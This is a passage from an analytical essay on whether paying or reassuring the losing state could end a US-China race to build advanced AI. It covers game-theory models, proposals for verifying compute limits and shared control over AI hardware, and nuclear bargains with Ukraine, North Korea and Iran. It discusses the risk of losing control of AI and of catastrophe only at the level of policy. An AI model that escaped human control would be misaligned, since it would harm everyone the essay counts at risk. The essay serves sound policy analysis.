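where *c* is its cost of fighting and *δ* is how much it values the next round compared with this one. Suppose a war would cost it as much as the whole territory yields in one round, and *δ* is 0.9. It then loses 1 percent of the territory per round. If it starts with half, it will have disappeared after about 50 rounds without a war.

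In Fearon's model, peace breaks down when a small concession suddenly makes the state that receives it much stronger, for example by letting its army cross a river that had protected the other side. A state may then fight rather than give up even a little.

Advanced AI could produce either pattern. If progress is steady and the loser can resume work at any time, the two sides could exchange small cuts for small payments. But a lead might also grow quickly once AI does much of the work of building better AI. A state that stopped for a year could then lose its chance to catch up. Even if progress were steady, Fearon's result offers the loser little comfort, because a peaceful series of concessions can still end its independence.

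### What if the money arrives but the recipient depends on the winner?

Even if the winner paid in full and on time, the losing state could still have to rely on it for defense, because AI might help the winner design new weapons or carry out cyberattacks that the loser could not stop by itself. The loser's factories and banks might run on the winner's models. Its officials and citizens might get much of their information from systems trained in the winner's country, with no reliable way to tell whether the answers were slanted.

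Dennis and colleagues describe a milder form of this dependence, in which most countries rely on foreign AI for growth and public services but have little influence over how companies develop it. Many governments may accept this, as they accept relying on foreign aircraft and software. A country like China, which expects to be able to defend itself against the United States, would find it much harder to accept.

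Dependence on the winner can make a payment inadequate even when the loser fully trusts the promise. Suppose that, in the earlier example, dependence would reduce a state's payoff by 20. If the state stops racing, it is certain to become dependent, so the promised 40 is worth only 20. If it races, it becomes dependent only if its rival wins, which happens 40 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 30 − (0.4 × 20) = 22, so the state races.

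A larger payment could make up the difference, but only if the state is willing to accept money for its independence, and some governments may not be. Cash also does little to make the state less dependent. Indian chemical companies that resented the price of foreign technology could develop their own, and one did. A state that had promised not to build advanced AI would have to break the agreement to develop its own.

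States may therefore insist on a right to leave a treaty limiting AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will want this right because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke suggests a notice period of four months, based partly on how fast companies can build a large data center. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. A short notice period protects the losing state's independence, but the winning state could also use it to leave quickly.

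Some governments may also care about relative gains, or how much they get compared with a rival. Suppose a state subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own. It would value the promised split, with 40 for itself and 60 for its rival, at 10. It would value the race, in which each side can expect 30, at 15, so it would race even if it fully trusted the promise.

### If both sides fear the same disaster

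A shared danger would make the AI case much more like the ozone case. A state that feared losing control of AI would have its own reason to stop racing, just as countries had their own reason to give up CFCs.

The table shows what racing is worth to each state in the example as the risk of catastrophe increases. In the middle column, a state gets nothing from the prize if there is a catastrophe, and in the right-hand column it also loses 100, because a catastrophe could destroy things it already has.

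| Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing if catastrophe leaves nothing | Value of racing if catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 25 |
| 20% | 30 | 10 |
| 30% | 25 | −5 |
| 50% | 15 | −35 |
| 70% | 5 | −65 |

If catastrophe is valued at zero, a promise worth 5 is better than racing when the risk of catastrophe is above 70 percent. That threshold falls to about 23 percent if catastrophe counts as a loss of 100.

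Fear of catastrophe also reduces how much the loser must trust the winner. At a 20 percent risk, the loser needed to be 71 percent sure that the winner would pay the full 40. That falls to about 14 percent if the loser counts catastrophe as a loss of 100. Payment and fear together can therefore be enough to secure a deal, even when neither would be enough alone.

These figures assume that the agreement removes the risk completely. That is a large assumption if the winner goes on to build the same AI by itself, because, unlike the damage from CFCs, the whole disaster could come from that one state. If the agreement only halved the risk, the 23 percent threshold would rise to about 36 percent.

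*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting countries keep using existing AI but stopping them all from developing more dangerous systems. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. No state would win the race while the agreement lasted, so none would have to trust a winner to share.

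They argue that governments should not accept even a 10 percent chance of extinction. In the example, a state that saw a 10 percent risk would accept 5 to stop only if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 300. A government might well count it as that bad if it thought the catastrophe would kill its whole population, though probably not if it expected serious but temporary damage.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a model in which two states choose whether to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike many earlier models, theirs allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race.

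In this model, if both states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, under some conditions each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause too. Under others, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. A losing state may therefore need more persuading than the leader, even when both face the same danger.

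In Roussel and colleagues' model, it takes less fear of catastrophe to make states pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. A promise to compensate the loser with a share of the benefits would reduce that advantage if the loser believed it.

### How hostility increases the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the value of losing affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

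A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any of them is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. The authors also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With two teams and *μ* = 1, their formulas give these risks:

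| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every column, because a team that can accept losing has less reason to neglect safety. Enmity (*e*) depends partly on hatred and partly on what the loser expects to get. If the winner and loser split the gains 95 to 5, *e* would be about 0.95 and the risk without information about capability would be 47 percent. With a 60 to 40 split, the risk would fall to zero. Both teams would have to believe that the winner would honor the split before they chose how careful to be, so the commitment problem remains.

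The zero comes from a very simple model and should not be taken literally. Real states choose their safety level more than once, and their enmity toward each other varies. The more useful general result is that a believable payment can make a race safer even if it does not persuade anyone to stop.

The table also shows that, for the same level of enmity, the risk is higher when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. Inspectors who reported on each side's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, unless they also enforced an agreement to stop.

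### Do American and Chinese leaders share the fear?

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on September 24, 2026. Xi urged safeguards and human control over AI, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue a dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

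This shows that both governments see some common danger, but not that either fears it enough to stop racing. "Misuse and abuse" suggests people using AI to do harm, while Xi's emphasis on human control is closer to the fear of AI acting on its own. However, China is behind the United States, by about seven months according to Finke, and a trailing country has a reason to call for limits whether or not it is afraid.

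Trump's position is the bigger obstacle to a deal based on shared fear, because the White House opposes global governance of AI. Neither president has accepted a limit on how capable his country's AI may become. Each would give up little by opening a safety channel, and both would want one even if they intended to race as fast as possible.

After the Trump-Xi summit, analysts described AI as a risk that the United States and China share but expected competition to continue (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Others had warned that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, 2026).

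Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control will probably grow. They point to warnings from prominent researchers and to a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Public opinion could eventually change American policy, but it is only indirect evidence of what leaders believe.

### Could the winner make its promise believable?

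Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a promise closely related to payment. One difficulty is that a penalty that looks large today may seem small to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Another is that a government that sincerely intends restraint may be replaced, or may become more aggressive once it can dominate others.

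Public promises help a little, since a state that breaks them damages its reputation. But reputation matters most to a state that needs others to cooperate with it later. Expensive gestures are also weak evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive state would make them too if they prevented an attack on it until it was strong enough to do as it liked.

**Payment in advance** avoids some of this because the loser keeps the money whatever the winner does later. In the example, an advance of just over 25, plus the 5 it can enforce, leaves the loser better off than racing. The winner would still keep almost 70, so it should be willing to pay.

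But if the prize were worth $10 trillion, the advance would be about $2.5 trillion, and the recipient could take the money and race anyway. Instalments would limit that risk, but each would have to arrive before the loser gave up the means to resume its program. Otherwise the last payments would again depend on the winner's goodwill.

A fixed sum might look trivial after an economic boom. Equity, such as a 10 percent stake in the winner's AI companies, would at least grow in value with the companies.

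Shares are only as secure as the laws of the country where the company is based. The winner's government could cancel them, block the dividends or move the most valuable work to a state project. China has reason to worry about this because Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Voting shares would give the loser more protection, but few governments would let a rival vote on how to run their most important AI company.

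The winner could place money or property with an independent third party and lose it if it broke its promise. To deter the winner from paying only 5 of the promised 40, these assets would have to be worth more to it than the 35 it would save.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with such an escrow. If the winner gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. The sum has to be large enough to deter a country that AI has enriched, yet small enough for that country's politicians to accept. And a sufficiently powerful winner might take the assets back by force.

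Patell and Guest suggest AI chips as one of the better candidates for collateral. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would then have to attack its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Patell and Guest also mention historical artifacts, because AI would not make them more plentiful. They consider all these schemes speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to one today.

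Verification works better for an agreement in which everyone stops than for one in which the winner pays later, because inspectors can check what a state is doing now but not what it will choose to do when it is much stronger.

Scher and colleagues would begin by locating the specialized chips that developers use to train AI. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods.

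They admit that their plan would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information. It would also be far more intrusive than the air-monitoring stations that some parties to the ozone treaty are reluctant to host. But the two sides would not have to trust each other's intentions if each could detect cheating early enough to restart its own program.

It is harder to verify that a winner's AI is safe for its rivals. Patell and Guest explain that inspectors would need to know that the winner has no secret systems and that its declared systems cannot or will not help it attack. Developers do not yet know how to make AI reliably refuse to help with an attack, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply remove some of its safeguards. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

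**Shared control** comes closest to removing the commitment problem, because the loser keeps the power to respond if the winner cheats. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China govern their agreement through an Executive Council. Finke discusses proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key.

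A key would protect the loser much more than the Fund's voting rules protected aid recipients, because the loser could use it to stop the AI itself as well as decisions about money. But the leader would have to give its rival a veto over its most valuable technology while still ahead. The rival could use the veto to demand more money or to settle an unrelated dispute. The keys would also have to keep working as the technology changed. If the leader could build new chips without the locks, it could escape the arrangement at about the time the loser most needed protection.

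Finke does not assume that such keys will be available. Without them, a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. Reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still had much to gain from trading with countries that lacked it, which Finke considers uncertain.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether AI will make anyone dominant, or expect the leader's advantage to be temporary. The loser then needs protection only until it can catch up or negotiate a new balance, and several imperfect measures together might be enough to provide it. For example, Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide their models. Neither measure would stop a government determined to break its promises, but each could make doing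 so slower, more visible and more damaging to that government.

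## Has payment bought restraint where security was at stake?

Governments have offered money, fuel and reactors to countries that might otherwise have kept or built nuclear weapons. If the Multilateral Fund succeeded only because refrigerators and foam matter little to national security, these bargains should have failed, but their record is mixed. Ukraine gave up every nuclear warhead on its territory, North Korea stopped making plutonium for eight years, and Iran stayed within agreed limits for more than three. But Russia later invaded Ukraine, and the North Korean and Iranian agreements collapsed.

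### Ukraine exchanged its warheads for reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads, along with some 2,500 smaller tactical ones. Ukraine had sent the tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992 without securing payment, but it bargained harder over the rest. It wanted to know who would protect the country afterward, who would pay for the valuable uranium in the warheads and who would cover the cost of destroying the missiles. It also wanted a say in how the weapons would be eliminated.

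The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a deal on January 14, 1994. Russia would dismantle the warheads and send Ukraine fuel rods for its nuclear power stations, made with an equivalent amount of diluted uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. In a private letter, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, also promised to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads, and officials later agreed to write off $400–520 million of its energy debt. Russia left Yeltsin's promise out of the public text because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

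Ukraine and Russia exchanged warheads for fuel in small steps. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash, so the United States advanced it $60 million to start production. Ukrainian experts watched the Russians take the warheads apart, which reassured them that Russia would not reuse the weapons. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt almost stopped the final shipments, but the last trains left on May 31, a day before the deadline.

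The uranium in Ukraine's strategic warheads was worth roughly $1.1 billion, judging by the price in a separate American deal. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian warheads for an expected $12 billion. That was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads, or $600,000 per warhead.

The payments Ukraine received were much like the Fund's payments for incremental costs. They covered the value of the uranium as fuel and part of the cost of demolition. Nobody tried to put a price on the protection the weapons might have given Ukraine.

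Ukraine received a political promise for that protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain undertook to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from using force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned their compliance. None of the three promised to defend Ukraine if another broke these commitments. Ukraine had asked for a treaty on security guarantees, but Pifer reports that American officials "pushed back hard". During the 1994 talks, American officials also put on record that the Ukrainian and Russian word for "guarantee" would have the weaker meaning of the English word "assurance".

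Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As Russian troops moved into Crimea, Budjeryn (2014) asked in *The Budapest Memorandum* what the assurances were worth and how they could be enforced. They were worth very little, and very little could be done to enforce them. Ukraine called for the promised consultations in March 2014, but Russia's foreign minister did not take part. That October, Ukraine registered the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) with the United Nations, almost 20 years after signing it.

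Polskie Radio faults the other signatories for not doing enough to stop Russia. The United States and Britain eventually sent large amounts of weapons and money, and between 2022 and 2024 Congress approved about $175 billion in spending related to the war. The memorandum did not require any of this, so Ukraine could not count on such help when it gave up the warheads.

Russia and the United States delivered the promised fuel and money while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold indefinitely, and after the last warheads left in June 1996, Ukraine had nothing comparable to withhold if Russia broke it.

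### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

Some people argue that Ukraine gave up nothing of military value because it could not have fired the missiles. The two governments stated that a launch needed orders from both the Russian military command and the Ukrainian president. Russia had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

Ukrainian officers studied what an independent nuclear force would require and found the technical obstacles daunting. Warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, and many were due to expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and would have needed its own supply of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and decays over time. The program would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing.

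Others think Ukraine could have overcome these obstacles. In the fall of 1993, American officials were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian troops guarded the stored warheads. Ukrainians also staffed the missile launch posts and the bombers. The Americans thought Ukraine might become technically able to launch the missiles on its own, and a Ukrainian factory had built the most modern ones. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that year in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Some officials in the first Bush administration had held a similar view.

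Ukraine probably had no usable deterrent in 1994, but it did have materials, engineers and missiles that no other new nuclear state had started with. With several years and a lot of money, it might have built a small force, but Russia and the United States would both have opposed this, and Russia might have attacked before the force was ready. Nobody can know whether such a force would have prevented the invasion of Crimea 20 years later. Ukraine was somewhat like a state that gives up a promising AI program before building anything dangerous.

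### North Korea froze its reactors in exchange for oil

In the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. The United States considered bombing the site in 1994, but that October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze all three reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor them.

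In return, a group of countries led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was running. The new reactors would have a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts, compared with the roughly 255 megawatts that the three frozen reactors would have had.

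The agreement tied the hardest steps to progress on two new reactors. North Korea did not have to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production until much of the first reactor was complete, but it had to do so before receiving the key nuclear parts. It would finish dismantling its old reactors when both new ones were ready, and until then it kept the means to resume producing plutonium.

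Both sides delayed. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and the money for oil was often late. The United States waited until 2000 to lift most of the trade restrictions it had promised to ease. The target date for the new reactors was 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Pakistan's president later said that the scientist A. Q. Khan's network had supplied about two dozen centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment. The freeze in the Agreed Framework named only the plutonium facilities, but the Framework also included North Korea's promise to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment.

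American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002 and said it had admitted to the program. North Korea later denied this. The donors stopped supplying oil in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The United States had also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. In October 2002 North Korea accused it of breaking this promise, because President George W. Bush had included the country in an "axis of evil" and his administration had listed it as a possible nuclear target. This may have been an excuse, since the enrichment purchases began years earlier. But a state that doubted the promise would have had a reason to keep a second route to a bomb.

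The freeze still achieved a lot. North Korea produced no new plutonium for eight years, and its two larger reactors deteriorated until they were no longer worth finishing. Without the agreement, North Korea could have had enough plutonium for dozens of bombs by 2002. After the agreement collapsed, it extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring, which was enough for about five or six bombs.

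Critics say that the agreement rewarded a cheating government, and the large enrichment plant that North Korea showed American visitors in 2010 supports their suspicion about its intentions. But one of those visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that the United States reacted to an enrichment program still years from producing a weapon by giving up control over plutonium that was ready to use. He is persuasive about the 2002 decision, though he does not show that more oil and finished reactors would have led North Korea to disarm completely.

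### Iran accepted limits, and the United States stopped paying

The 2015 nuclear deal, by contrast, required Iran to make large cuts to its nuclear program before most of the sanctions ended. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, and disabled an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

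The IAEA confirmed the cuts in January 2016. Iran could then sell its oil more freely and use money that foreign banks had frozen. The US Treasury put the frozen money at more than $100 billion, about half of which Iran could spend.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*, his administration objected that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear program too little and left out its missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Other critics feared that Iran could cheat despite the inspections. The most important limits on enrichment were also due to expire after 10 to 15 years, and Iran could spend its oil income on armed groups abroad.

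These were serious objections, but IAEA reports showed that Iran was keeping to the terms. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran continued to comply at first, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. It went above the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

The United States could reverse its concessions faster than Iran could. A president could restore sanctions with a signature, as 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in March 2015. Rebuilding a uranium stock took Iran much longer. The deal gave Iran no compensation if the United States left and included no promise not to attack Iran.

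Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. After an April ceasefire, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on June 17 that offered more money and a stronger security promise than the 2015 deal. According to Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, the two countries promised not to attack or threaten each other. Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States would allow oil sales immediately and end all sanctions in a final deal, to be negotiated within 60 days. Analysts quoted by Hussain (2026), in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one*, saw a return to the familiar exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

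The security promise had problems from the start. Israel's prime minister said his country was not bound by the memorandum, although the text also covered the two sides' allies. Trump threatened to resume attacks if Iran did not reach a final deal.

The memorandum collapsed within a month. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) traces the collapse mainly to a dispute over who controlled shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran attacked ships that used a route outside its control, and the United States responded with airstrikes, blockaded Iranian ports again and revoked Iran's permission to sell oil. The memorandum had also promised a $300 billion reconstruction fund, more than 60 times what the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1991, but nobody had settled where the money would come from.

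The deadline for a final deal passed in August. By late September, mediators were discussing a plan to reopen the strait first, then end the blockade and later remove sanctions. AP's *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed on nuclear issues, timing and who should move first. On December 5, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if the United States was serious about them, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). A commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said the same day that the strait remained closed.

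Force has had mixed results too. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, a larger physical setback than the 2015 deal imposed. But inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran's highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. The IAEA is increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

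The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that bombing cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb and that a verifiable deal with clear benefits has the best chance of success. The best evidence for this is the period from 2016 to 2018, when Iran had far less enriched uranium than in 2025 and inspectors knew where it was.

### Did peaceful technology persuade countries to give up the bomb?

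The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extends a similar bargain to nearly every country. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise never to acquire such weapons. In return, the treaty confirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and requires members to cooperate in sharing it. The five recognized nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, long before the treaty, and the United States and other suppliers spent the next decade exporting research reactors and training foreign scientists. Recipients generally promised to use this help peacefully, but they did not have to renounce nuclear weapons. Canada gave India a reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its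 first nuclear test, in 1974, and has never joined the treaty. The United States also supplied Iran's first research reactor, which began operating in 1967.

Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's support for peaceful nuclear energy as an example of using benefits to encourage participation. But this support is a weak reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the IAEA gives technical help to all its members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty. Its technical cooperation fund was also small, at about €90 million a year in the early 2020s, and much of the work concerned medicine, farming and water.

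Access to commercial reactors was a bigger incentive. In 1992 the main exporting countries agreed to sell nuclear equipment only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, with an exception for the recognized nuclear powers. But they exempted India in 2008, so it gained access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. The Multilateral Fund has never made a similar exemption for a country outside the Montreal Protocol.

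Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help spreads weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, reported a similar pattern for IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle. Such studies are hard to interpret, partly because a government already interested in a bomb has more reason to ask for civilian help.

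Nicholas Miller was more reassuring in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argued that a civilian program adds technical skill but also makes secret work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, since the country depends on foreign fuel and parts. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the type of help. Training people to separate plutonium contributes far more to a weapons program than training them to use isotopes in hospitals.

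The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably does restrain its members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) that membership reduced the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, even after they allowed for the fact that countries with little interest in such weapons were more likely to join. There is much less evidence that civilian nuclear aid made them join. Many had no wish for a bomb, and several that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American military protection.

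South Korea shows how much an ally's protection could matter. It was exploring nuclear weapons in the 1970s and planned to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States warned that this would endanger the alliance and American financing for a civilian reactor. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early the next year. Giving up the weapon let it keep an ally that already had troops on its territory.

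### What separates the bargains that lasted

| | Main payment | How fast the recipient could resume | How the other side could stop cooperating | Security promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Fuel, debt relief and demolition aid, during the transfers | Very slowly, once the warheads had gone | Break the assurances after the transfers | Respect for its borders, with no duty to defend it |
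| North Korea, 1994 | Oil every year and reactors later | Within months | Withhold oil or delay the reactors | No nuclear threat or attack by the United States |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief after the first cuts | Over months or years | Restore sanctions | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civilian technology, with no fixed sum | Three months' notice, then usually years of work | Refuse exports | None in the treaty, though some members have allies |

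The cases in the table suggest that being able to reverse a concession helps a state hold the other side to its promises, but makes the concession less likely to last. North Korea could restart its reactor within months, which gave the United States a reason to keep sending oil but also let North Korea restart the reactor when the deal failed. Ukraine could not take back its warheads, so its disarmament lasted, but it had little means of making Russia respect the promise that mattered most. A state that stops racing to build AI might likewise have little means of enforcing the promises made to it.

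The collapse of the North Korean and Iranian deals does not show that payment is useless when security is at stake, because in both cases the recipient stopped important nuclear work and the payer then failed to deliver some or all of what it had promised. It is impossible to say whether full and prompt payment would have been enough, though North Korea's secret purchases suggest that it might not have been. Iran's record up to 2018 is more encouraging, but the limits had been in force for only two years by then.

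Payment looks more effective in some other cases. Over 20 years, ending in 2013, Russia delivered all 500 tonnes of bomb uranium that the United States had agreed to buy. The two countries were nuclear rivals, and neither gave the other a new security guarantee in return. But Russia was selling a surplus and kept thousands of warheads, much as armed forces kept their halon stocks under the Montreal Protocol.

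Egypt and Israel made a harder bargain in their 1979 peace treaty. Israel returned the Sinai, a desert that had served as a buffer against attack, and Egypt accepted limits on the forces it could station there. The United States gave both countries large amounts of aid, including about $1.3 billion in military aid to Egypt in most years since 1987. The peace has lasted for more than 45 years. The payer was a powerful third country that both sides wanted as a partner, and international observers monitor the Sinai. In a race between the United States and China, no outside country is rich and strong enough to do the same.

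Libya's experience suggests the opposite. It gave up its nuclear program in 2003 in return for better relations and an end to sanctions. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the Libyan agreement had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it.

These are a few well-known cases, and crises attract more attention than bargains that hold. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their Soviet weapons at about the same time as Ukraine and with much less argument, and Russia has invaded neither. Both kept much closer ties with Russia than Ukraine did, which may explain their safety better than any assurance they received. Earlier outcomes also influenced later ones, since governments that saw what happened to Libya and Ukraine had more reason to doubt the next offer.
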